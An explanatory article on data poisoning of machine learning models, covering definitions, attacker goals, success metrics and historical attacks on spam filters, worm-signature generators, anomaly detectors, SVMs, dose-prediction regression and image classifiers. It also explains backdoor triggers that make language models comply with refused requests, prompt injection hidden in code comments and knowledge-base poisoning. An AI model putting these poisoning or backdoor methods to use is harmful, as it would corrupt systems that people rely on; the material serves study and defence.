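# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning: how they work, their history and their use by attackers

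## What data poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data so that the model fails or behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into servers or changing code, by adding false or altered examples to material that engineers will later train on. Much of that material comes from strangers, such as emails that users mark as spam, files that customers upload for scanning, and pages that anyone can put on the web.

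### How a model learns

A malware detector is one example of a machine learning system. It decides whether a file is harmful, and engineers build it from examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect many files, label each one "harmful" or "harmless", and turn each into a list of numbers that describe features such as its size and which system functions it calls. The detector is a mathematical function that takes such a list and returns a verdict. The verdict for a given file depends on adjustable numbers inside the function, called parameters. A simple detector might have thousands of parameters, and a large language model might have hundreds of billions.

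Training is the search for good values of those parameters. For each example, a formula called the loss gives a penalty, close to zero when the verdict agrees with the label and large when it confidently contradicts it. The training algorithm nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average penalty, then does so again, many thousands of times. Write $x_i$ for a file, $y_i$ for its label, $\theta$ for the parameters and $f_\theta$ for the detector, and the whole business comes to

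$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

That formula uses only the training set, so the loss measures each verdict against its label whether or not the label is correct. If somebody has labelled a piece of ransomware "harmless", the verdict "harmful" incurs a penalty on that example, and training pushes the parameters towards the false answer just as it would towards a true one. Correctly labelled examples of similar files will usually outweigh a single false label, but an attacker can target a part of the data where correctly labelled examples are scarce.

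*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, traces models' vulnerability to poisoning to an assumption that all machine learning makes: that the training data fairly represent what the model will meet in use. Attackers who poison the data deliberately make this assumption false.

Even a cleverer algorithm couldn't distinguish a planted pattern from a genuine one using the training data alone. Suppose every program from an honest software company contains the same odd string of text. A good malware detector should learn that the string is a sign of harmlessness. If an attacker writes an equally odd string into a thousand harmless programs, the training set contains the same regularity. The two cases differ in who added the string and why, and the training data doesn't include that information.

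### The standard definition

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that the term "poisoning" is underspecified. Some researchers use it only for tampering with data that the victim then trains on, while others also include tampering with the training process and handing the victim a finished, corrupted model.

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples, while in model poisoning the adversary controls the model itself or its parameters. The report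 dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2008. It also cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a planted pattern such as an odd string cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

A more recent survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), defines data poisoning as manipulating the data so that standard learning procedures "inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective". This seems to capture what is odd about the attack, which is that the victim carries it out on their own computers, with code that works correctly.

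An attacker could also poison training data by deletion, keeping certain examples out of the training set. Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the literature deals with insertion and substitution, and they call deletion understudied.

### What attackers want

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) classifies attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which the attacker wants it to keep getting right.

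In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model fail on all kinds of inputs. A poisoned malware detector, for example, might raise so many false alarms or miss so much malware that its owners switch it off. Vassilev and colleagues point out that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals such an attack because accuracy falls so far. Attacking modern deep networks this way also often requires modifying a large proportion of the training data, according to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024).

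A targeted attack makes the model wrong about chosen inputs without affecting its output on others. The target may be a single malicious program that the attacker wants the model to classify as harmless, or a whole group, such as every program built with a certain tool. An attacker who controls the labels can easily get a single program through by submitting several near-copies of it marked "harmless", so most research looks at the harder case in which the attacker has no control over labels.

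A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoored malware detector works as well as ever, except that it lets through any malicious program carrying the trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special kind of targeted attack, which is defensible because the damage again falls on selected inputs. Most writers separate the two, though, because a targeted attack fixes its inputs in advance, while a backdoor will admit programs that the attacker hasn't written yet. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the input at the moment of use.

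*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi and Meyer, 2020) describes such an attack on malware detectors. Security companies often train these detectors on crowdsourced threat feeds. An attacker can submit files to the feeds but can't control how the company labels them. The attacker therefore adds an inconspicuous pattern to harmless programs and submits them, and the company correctly labels them harmless. The detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless programs, so the attacker later adds it to malware to avoid detection. The attack worked on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives 2% as an example of the share of training data the attack needed to poison.

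Poisoning can have aims beyond these three. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned examples made it easier to infer confidential facts about the rest of the training set. They also add misuse as an aim for attacks on systems that generate text or images. For instance, an attacker could plant a backdoor phrase that makes a model comply with any request its developer had trained it to refuse.

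### What attackers know and control

Attack papers differ widely in how much knowledge and access they assume the attacker has, and a reader who overlooks these assumptions will misjudge the results. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's design and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives the worst case, which defenders should test against. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send files to the detector and see how it classifies them. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. Cinà and colleagues also specify whether the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs the model should get wrong, which earlier work had left implicit. Some attacks don't work as intended without this knowledge.

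Keeping the detector secret gives it limited protection. An attacker can gather similar files, train a stand-in detector, develop poison that works against it, and submit that poison to the real company's feed. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks carry over with high probability under mild conditions, and most black-box poisoning works this way. But *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), which deals with general damage, found that attackers who have the training data but know nothing about the model produce weak attacks that often fail against deep networks.

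An attacker's control, especially over labels, matters as much as their knowledge. Label flipping changes only the labels, while a clean-label attack slightly alters the files and leaves each with a label that a human checker would accept. The attack on threat feeds has to be clean-label because the company's own antivirus tools or analysts assign the labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that a backdoor attacker cannot control the labels, and note that a clean-label attack typically requires more poisoned examples.

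An attacker's access also depends on who runs the training. A company may train its detector from scratch on collected files, or fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set. In both cases the attacker reaches only some of the data. If the company outsources the training to a dishonest contractor, the contractor controls everything, but the company can still test the finished detector on its own files. Cinà and colleagues observe that this test would expose a crude availability attack but not a backdoor. One exception they mention is "sponge" poisoning, an availability attack that slows the model without reducing its accuracy.

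### Measuring an attack

Three numbers recur in nearly every experiment, and Fendley and colleagues give formal definitions of them. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned:

$$\text{poison rate} = \frac{\text{number of poisoned training examples}}{\text{number of all training examples}}$$

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attackers try to lower clean accuracy in an availability attack, but in a targeted or backdoor attack they try to preserve it so that the poisoning goes unnoticed.

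In a hypothetical example, a company trains a malware detector on a million files, and an attacker has doctored 1,000 of them, a poison rate of 0.1%. Testers add the trigger to 500 malicious programs, and the detector labels 450 of them safe, an attack success rate of 90%. On ordinary files, the detector is right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained without the poison. The backdoor is excellent for the attacker because it usually works and barely lowers accuracy on ordinary files. However, the success rate needs a baseline. If the unpoisoned detector would have missed 100 of those 500 programs anyway, the poison accounts for only 350 of the 450 misses.

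The rate also doesn't show the absolute number of poisoned files. A thousand files make up 0.1% of a million but only 0.001% of a hundred million, and whether an attacker's difficulty grows with the rate or with the number has to be tested by experiment. Older descriptions of a rate as small can mislead when the training set is very large. In their table of attacks on image classifiers, Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A tenth of that is more than a trillion tokens, which is more than any outsider would write.

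Raising the poison rate generally raises the attack success rate and lowers clean accuracy, with diminishing returns after a point. Fendley and colleagues also measure persistence, the attack success rate after a later change to the model, such as further training on clean data. For models that write text, success is often a matter of degree, so researchers may score each output from 0 to 1, for example on how insulting it is, and average the scores.

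### Language models learn in stages

An ordinary malware detector goes through one round of training, perhaps with regular updates, while a language model goes through several, and outsiders can influence each one in a different way.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, mostly text from the web. The model learns to predict the next token. Nobody labels the data, because the right answer at each point is whatever token comes next in the text. An attacker who writes a web page therefore writes both the examples and their labels, which makes the distinction between flipped and clean labels less clear than it was for the malware detector.

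Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it to imitate sample answers, then train it on comparisons in which people have marked one answer as better than another, using reinforcement learning to reward the preferred sort of answer. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining and of higher quality, but developers may use many human contributors, any of whom could be hostile. Pretraining and post-training both change the model's parameters, so both are open to data poisoning.

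In retrieval, by contrast, the system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents affect that one answer but don't change the model's parameters.

### Where poisoning stops

Several other attacks can get the same piece of malware past the detector. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the attacker altered. With a few hypothetical changes, the malware detector example can illustrate each one.

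In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious file until a trained detector classifies it as safe. The changes don't affect what the file does, and the attacker doesn't interfere with the detector's training. Researchers found an evasion that worked broadly against Cylance's AI malware detector, which Vassilev and colleagues class as a demonstration rather than an attack in the wild. People confuse evasion with backdoor attacks because both involve altering the file. One way to tell them apart is to show the same altered file to a detector trained on clean data. If that detector catches the file and the poisoned one doesn't, the fault came from training.

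If the company replaced its detector with a language model that reads a program's code and writes a verdict, an attacker could leave a comment in the code telling the model to report the program as safe. This attack, called prompt injection, does not change the model's parameters. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that Vassilev and colleagues compare to the decades-old one behind attacks on databases.

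Suppose this system looks up threat reports before it answers, and the attacker plants a false report describing the malware as harmless. The literature calls this "knowledge base poisoning", and to the customer it resembles a targeted attack. But Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the model reads when it is used, not something it learned from. Deleting the planted report keeps it out of the next answer, whereas deleting a poisoned file from the training set changes nothing until somebody retrains the detector. A planted web page can serve as both kinds of attack if a system retrieves it today and a developer collects it for pretraining next year.

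An attacker might instead change the parameters directly, by breaking into the company's systems or by offering a free detector for download that contains a backdoor. In the NIST taxonomy, this is model poisoning, which is a kind of poisoning attack but not data poisoning. The same term covers a malicious change sent by a participant in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send in changes to the parameters. The resulting backdoor may be identical to one that came from poisoned files, but searching the training data for it could find nothing, because the data may be clean.

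Harmful fine-tuning is a borderline case. Someone trains a model further on a small, carefully chosen set of examples to remove its safety behaviour, and, as in poisoning, bad data change the model's parameters. However, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists it separately, and Vassilev and colleagues put the removal of a model's refusals by fine-tuning in the category of control over the model. When the same person chooses the data and runs the training, no one is deceived about the data.

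## The first attacks on filters that learn

Theorists worked out the effects of malicious training data about twenty years before anyone tried it on a working filter. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning, under which an algorithm learns a rule if, from enough random examples, it very probably produces a version of the rule that is nearly always right. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) extended his algorithms so that they provably tolerated a certain rate of errors in the examples. He suspected that learning might be feasible only when errors were very rare.

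### How much malicious error a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), largely confirmed that suspicion. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\beta$ it comes from an adversary who has unlimited computing power, knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and may supply anything.

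Suppose engineers want a spam filter that lets through less than a share $\varepsilon$ of spam and blocks less than a share $\varepsilon$ of legitimate mail, whatever mix of mail turns up. Suppose also that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message. Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions, no algorithm can guarantee such a filter unless

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

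For an error of 10%, the limit is one example in eleven, or about 9.1%. More data or a faster computer would not raise it.

They proved it by constructing two situations that yield identical training data. With email, for example, newsletters could be spam and invoices legitimate in situation A, and the other way round in situation B. All other mail is easy to sort. In each situation, whichever of the two is spam makes up 10% of all spam, and the other makes up 10% of legitimate mail.

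Suppose the adversary now controls one example in eleven. In A, the adversary plants invoices among the spam examples, so every eleven contain, on average, ten honest examples (nine ordinary spams and one newsletter) and one planted invoice. In B, the adversary plants newsletters instead, which gives the same mix. The adversary can do the same with the legitimate examples. An algorithm that learns only from the examples can't distinguish A from B, so it produces the same filter in both. In at least one of them, that filter gets 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail wrong.

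Random labelling errors do much less harm than deliberate ones. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had shown that algorithms can learn some important kinds of rule despite random errors at any rate below 50%, because with enough data the correct labels reliably outnumber the wrong ones.

By the same bound, an adversary who controls a share $\beta$ of the examples can force an error of $\beta/(1-\beta)$. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a filter can halve this error by making random choices. In the email example, a filter that tosses a coin to classify each newsletter and invoice gets 5% wrong in both situations instead of risking 10% in one.

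An attacker who controls 1% of the training mail should be able to make an ideal filter misclassify only about 1% of messages, but the filters in use had no such guarantee.

### Bayesian spam filters

Bayesian spam filters caught on after the programmer Paul Graham published an essay called "A Plan for Spam" in August 2002. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, and gives the word a score:

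$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{share of spam with the word}}{\text{share of spam with the word} + \text{share of legitimate mail with the word}}$$

Suppose "meeting" occurs in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.1), or about 0.02, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The filter combines the scores of a message's words into a verdict.

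Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that the tricks weren't working and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He had argued the year before that the most useful innocent words are those like the names of a person's friends, which differ for each recipient and which spammers can't find out.

At a conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a filter called POPFile, presented a way to get spam past a filter that learns. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recounts that when he only padded a short spam with random words, 0.04% of the messages got through. He then added feedback. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words and used the ones that got through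 to train a second, "evil" filter. Each message contained a web bug, an image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message, so he could see which had arrived. This gave him a small set of words that would get a spam past that one user's filter. Blocking remote images stops the attack.

This was an evasion attack, because Graham-Cumming trained his own filter and not the victim's, but people called it "Bayesian poisoning". His 2006 article distinguishes attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail by turning innocent words into spammy ones in its database. An attacker can carry out the second kind only through the training data.

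Suppose an attacker sends 200 spam messages that contain "meeting", and the users mark them as spam. The word now occurs in 202 of 1,200 spam messages, or 16.8%, so its score rises to 0.168/(0.168 + 0.1), about 0.63. It now counts against a message instead of in its favour, so the filter starts to block legitimate mail that uses it, even though every message was labelled correctly.

Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd tried something like this in 2004. According to Graham-Cumming, they added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The NIST report's date of 2006 for the first known poisoning attack is therefore probably too late.

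Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack of his own, on a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. He sent it spam messages that each contained one made-up word. Each message added to the total amount of spam, so genuine spam words occurred in a smaller share of it and got lower scores. The attack reduced the share of spam caught from 99.8% to about 97%, and 101 spam messages were delivered. But it took 341,700 poison messages against 10,075 real ones, so 97% of all the messages were poison.

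He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He advised filter makers to deny spammers any feedback and to retrain their filters regularly. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had found in 2005 that retraining defeated the attacks they tried, even when the new training mail contained poison.

### Worm signatures

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Firewalls can stop a worm if they have its signature, a set of byte strings that identifies its traffic, but analysts can't write signatures by hand as fast as a worm spreads. In 2005 James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song presented Polygraph, a system that automatically derives signatures for polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their bytes in every copy. A few bytes usually have to stay the same for the worm to break in, and Polygraph looks for these by comparing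 a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of ordinary traffic. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was ordinary traffic.

That figure applies to accidental noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues designed a worm that sends a decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoy is harmless traffic that shares some random bytes with that copy but lacks the bytes that every copy needs. Polygraph groups similar traffic before it extracts a signature, and it tends to group each worm copy with its own decoy instead of with other worm copies. The strings that the copy and its decoy share are useless for detecting the next copy.

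Polygraph can also produce statistical signatures, which score byte strings much as a spam filter scores words. The decoys defeated these signatures by carrying overlapping fragments of strings that are fairly common in ordinary web traffic. Some innocent requests then scored higher than the worm. In one test, defenders had to choose between a threshold that flagged 11.74% of innocent traffic and one that missed every worm.

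With one decoy per worm copy, noise makes up 50% of the suspicious pool, and Perdisci and colleagues conclude that this is enough to stop Polygraph from reliably generating useful signatures. The attack didn't always succeed. Polygraph generates three types of signature, and one decoy per copy defeated all three at once in 44% of runs in one experiment and 20% in another. Two decoys per copy raised these rates to 62% and 85%. The team had to test its own reimplementation of Polygraph because the original software wasn't public.

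Running the suspicious traffic on a monitored server and keeping only what breaks in would filter out decoys. But Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), showed that Polygraph was vulnerable even when every sample in the suspicious pool was a real worm. They pointed out that researchers usually design learning algorithms for data from an indifferent source or a helpful teacher, whereas a worm's author is a "malicious teacher".

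In one of their attacks, every copy of the worm at first carries hundreds of unnecessary byte strings. One of Polygraph's methods builds its signature from the strings that all the samples share, so the signature requires the unnecessary ones too. Once the signature is in use, new copies of the worm leave out one of these strings and no longer match. When Polygraph updates the signature, new copies leave out another.

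Newsome and colleagues simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with 1,000 monitored addresses. They assumed that Polygraph would need five samples to stop an ordinary polymorphic worm, by which time the worm had infected about 0.5% of the machines. With 400 extra strings, the worm reached 33%, even though the simulation favoured the defenders by letting them distribute each new signature instantly. The attack doesn't work on Polygraph's statistical signatures, but Newsome and colleagues devised another that does. Both would now count as clean-label attacks.

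### The attack on SpamBayes

By 2006 the word "attack" covered many different things, and in March of that year Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed classifying attacks along three axes. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, applies these axes to email. An attack is causative if it influences the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only sends messages to a finished filter and watches what happens. It violates integrity if spam gets through, and availability if the filter blocks legitimate mail. It is also either targeted at one kind of message or indiscriminate.

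Graham-Cumming's 10,000 emails were an exploratory attack on integrity. In 2006, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok published a causative attack on availability against Autograph, another generator of worm signatures. The attacker's machine first behaves suspiciously so that Autograph starts collecting its traffic. It then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests, and Autograph learns to block such requests. The meaning of "availability" has since shifted. In Barreno's scheme, an attack that blocks one chosen email violates availability, but most writers today would call it a targeted attack.

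Nelson and colleagues attacked the availability of SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed a weak attacker who could write the body of an email but not its headers. Every attack email entered the training set correctly labeled as spam.

A "dictionary attack" uses emails that contain a very long list of words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A stronger one used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, because these included slang and common misspellings. The training set held 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, or 101 emails, the Usenet version made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would stop using such a filter and would then see all the spam.

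The dictionary attack worked with only 1% of the training messages poisoned, while the "meeting" example needed 200 out of 2,200, or 9%. The scoring formula explains much of the difference. In a mailbox of this size, 101 attack emails raise the score of a common word like "meeting" only from 0.02 to about 0.18. But they raise the score of a rare word, one that occurs in 5 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, from near 0 to about 0.95. Legitimate mail is full of rare words, and a dictionary email raises the scores of thousands of them at once. SpamBayes also ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and classifies each message using at most 150 of the most extreme words, so the rare words whose scores have flipped strongly affect the result.

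The 1% is a share of messages, though, and the attack emails were huge. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. Anyone who looked at the size of the emails would have noticed the attack.

The "focused attack" devised by Nelson and colleagues is harder to notice. A contractor, for example, might try to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client by sending the client spam that contains the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The filter then learns to treat those names as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed,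 the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

The researchers also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email, and excludes the email from training if it makes the filter noticeably worse at recognising legitimate mail. This caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, which harms only one message, because that message hasn't arrived when the defence runs its test. All these experiments used an archive of old email, much of it from the energy company Enron. Evidence of attempts to skew a live service, Gmail, came later.

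### Shifting a detector's idea of normal

Spam filters learn from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but many systems that watch networks for intruders have no examples of attacks to learn from. Instead, they build a model of normal traffic from recent data and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how an attacker could poison such an anomaly detector so that it would miss a later attack, and developed a defence.

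Their detector used principal component analysis, which analyzes the traffic on all of a network's links together to find the few patterns that account for most of its variation, such as the daily rise and fall in use. The detector treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and the rest as suspicious. An attacker who plans to flood a route can send extra, irregular traffic along it in advance. If there is enough of this traffic, variation on that route becomes one of the main patterns, and the flood no longer stands out.

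Sending all the extra traffic at once might set off the alarm, so the attacker builds it up slowly. A much simpler detector, for example, might retrain every week and raise an alarm if traffic is more than 20% above the previous week's level. An attacker who increases traffic by 10% a week would never trigger it, and traffic would more than double in eight weeks.

Regular retraining, which Graham-Cumming had recommended as a protection for spam filters, makes this possible. A spam filter's labels come from a person who corrects its mistakes, whereas an anomaly detector that trains on whatever it let through last week has no such check. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended poisoning from these simple detectors to the support vector machine, a widely used general-purpose classifier.

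## How poisoned examples change a model

A detector far simpler than a spam filter can show how false examples change what a model learns. Suppose it gives every item a suspicion score and labels an item hostile if the score is above a threshold. Training sets the threshold midway between the average scores of the benign and hostile examples. The benign examples score 0, 1 and 2, and the hostile ones 8, 9 and 10. The averages are 1 and 9, so the threshold is 5.

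An attacker now adds three items that score 9 and labels them benign, a technique called label flipping. The benign average rises to (0 + 1 + 2 + 9 + 9 + 9)/6 = 5, and the threshold moves to (5 + 9)/2 = 7. The clean detector would have caught a hostile item that scores 6, but the poisoned one lets it through.

The poisoned detector still classifies all six original examples correctly, so testing it on them would not reveal the poisoning. The damage falls between 5 and 7, where the training set has no original examples. Anyone who compares the three poisoned items with their labels will find them, as will anyone who notices that the trained detector classifies them as hostile. eCampusOntario's *Attack Method and Examples*, a 2025 textbook chapter, describes flipped data as looking clean on inspection because the attacker leaves the features alone, but that is true only if the inspector ignores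 the labels. The poison rate is also a third, which is more than most attackers could manage.

### Choosing the most damaging poison

Suppose the attacker can add only one item, labelled benign, but can choose its score $p$. The benign average becomes $(3+p)/4$, and the threshold becomes

$$t(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3+p}{4} + 9\right) = \frac{39+p}{8}$$

Each extra point of $p$ raises the threshold by one eighth. If scores run from 0 to 10, the attacker's best choice is 10, which puts the threshold at 6.125. That single example is enough to let through the hostile item scoring 6. If scores had no upper limit, one extremely high example could raise the threshold as far as the attacker wanted, though it would also be easy to spot. This is why researchers usually restrict poisoned examples to the range of the genuine data.

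The attacker has solved one problem nested inside another. Training turns the data into a threshold, and the attacker picks the data with that in mind. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the general form as

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The second part is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest loss $L$ on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ together with the poison $D_p$. In the first part, the attacker chooses the poison to make the resulting model do as badly as possible, by the attacker's measure $W$, on another set of examples $D'$. In an availability attack, $D'$ is a sample of ordinary inputs, while in a targeted attack it contains only the inputs the attacker wants the model to get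 wrong.

For the threshold detector, a short formula links the poison to the trained model. Most models have no such formula, and an attacker working by trial and error would have to retrain the model after every small change to the poison. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov found a way to avoid this for support vector machines in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

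A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them, with a penalty for examples that end up inside the gap or on the wrong side. Only those examples, and the ones exactly on the edge of the gap, affect where the boundary goes. At the best boundary, the examples satisfy a known set of equations. These equations must still hold if the attacker moves a poisoned example very slightly, so the attacker can solve them to find how the boundary shifts. This lets the attacker work out which way to move the example without retraining the model.

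The attack copies a genuine example and flips its label. It then calculates how much the model's loss on a separate sample would rise for a small change in each feature, the equivalent of the one eighth above. It moves the example a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, updates the boundary and repeats until further moves barely raise the loss. The steps have to be short because a long one could change which examples determine the boundary, and the equations would then no longer apply. The procedure can stop at a good position that isn't the best one.

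Biggio and his colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using 100 training images for models that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of a random image did much less harm. The optimised images looked like blends of the two digits. A 7 labelled as a 1, for example, developed a straighter lower stroke.

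One poisoned image in about a hundred is a poison rate of 1%, but a single image has unusually large influence when the training set is so small. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data. Biggio and his colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a related attack by Xiao and Eckert that uses optimisation to choose which labels to flip, without changing the examples themselves.

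### Poisoning a model that predicts drug doses

A regression model predicts a number instead of choosing a label from a short list, so an attacker can give a poisoned example any false value as well as false features. Jagielski and colleagues studied linear regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features. They used three public datasets, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third of them for training, and tested poison rates from 4% to 20%.

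The solution to linear regression also satisfies known equations, so they could calculate the effect of moving a poisoned record much as Biggio and his colleagues had. Their main improvement was to adjust the false value and the features together. The calculation moves each poisoned record away from the line the clean model would draw, and keeps moving it in whichever direction the line has begun to tilt. In the worst case, the poisoned model's average squared error was 155.7 times the clean model's.

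The warfarin model predicts a weekly dose from a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines. With a poison rate of 20% and a common form of regression called LASSO, the predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, by at least 139% for half of them, and by at least 359% for a tenth. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a rise of 139% would turn that into about 72 mg. At a poison rate of 8%, the change for half the patients was still 75%. (The text of the paper calls some of these figures averages, but its table gives them as quantiles, which is how they appear here.)

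This attack requires detailed knowledge of the training process. Jagielski and colleagues also devised a cruder attack that requires only the averages and correlations of the training data and the ability to query the model. It was usually less effective, but it generated poison in a fraction of a second instead of several minutes. Poison designed on a substitute dataset usually worked about as well as poison designed on the real one, though in one test on house prices it caused less than half as much error.

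The warfarin experiment was a laboratory study of a public dataset, and no patient received a dose from the poisoned model, although *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists it among "real-world" cases. It was also an availability attack, so a hospital that tested the model on trustworthy records would notice it. Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, which kept the error within 1% of the clean model's in their main tests. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) added a black-box attack, applied to a medical case, and a defence, tested on 26 datasets.

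### Poison with correct labels

In all these experiments the attacker sets the labels, which Biggio and his colleagues considered an important practical limitation. Clean-label attacks don't require the attacker to control the labels.

Poisoning doesn't need false labels. Suppose the attacker adds three correctly labelled benign items to the threshold detector's training data, each with an unusually high score of 7. The benign average rises to 4 and the threshold to 6.5, so the hostile item scoring 6 gets through. An attacker has even more freedom with images, because a pixel change that a person wouldn't notice can greatly alter what a neural network computes.

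A neural network that classifies images works in layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into more complex shapes. The second-to-last layer turns the image into a list of numbers called its features, and the final layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. Two images with nearly identical features will be assigned to the same class, even if they look nothing alike to a person.

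Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, based an attack on this, called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular picture of a fish, the target $t$, as a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, the base $b$, and looks for a poisoned image $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

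$f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$. The first term makes the poisoned image's features match those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, so that a person will label it a dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. When the network trains on the poisoned image, the final layer has to shift its boundary to classify that image as a dog. The fish has almost the same features, so the network classifies it as a dog too.

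Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which developers take a network someone else trained, freeze most of it and retrain only the final layer for their own task. The training set had 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, plus one poisoned image, a poison rate of about 0.06%. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

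The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to learn from, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. With more data, it might have had to misclassify an occasional dog.

Retraining the whole network made the attack much harder. A single poisoned frog image no longer made the network mistake an airplane for a frog, because training also changed the early layers. The poison had exploited flaws in those layers that made a frog's features resemble an airplane's. The poisoned image was correctly labelled as a frog, so training on it corrected the flaws, and its features resembled those of other frogs again.

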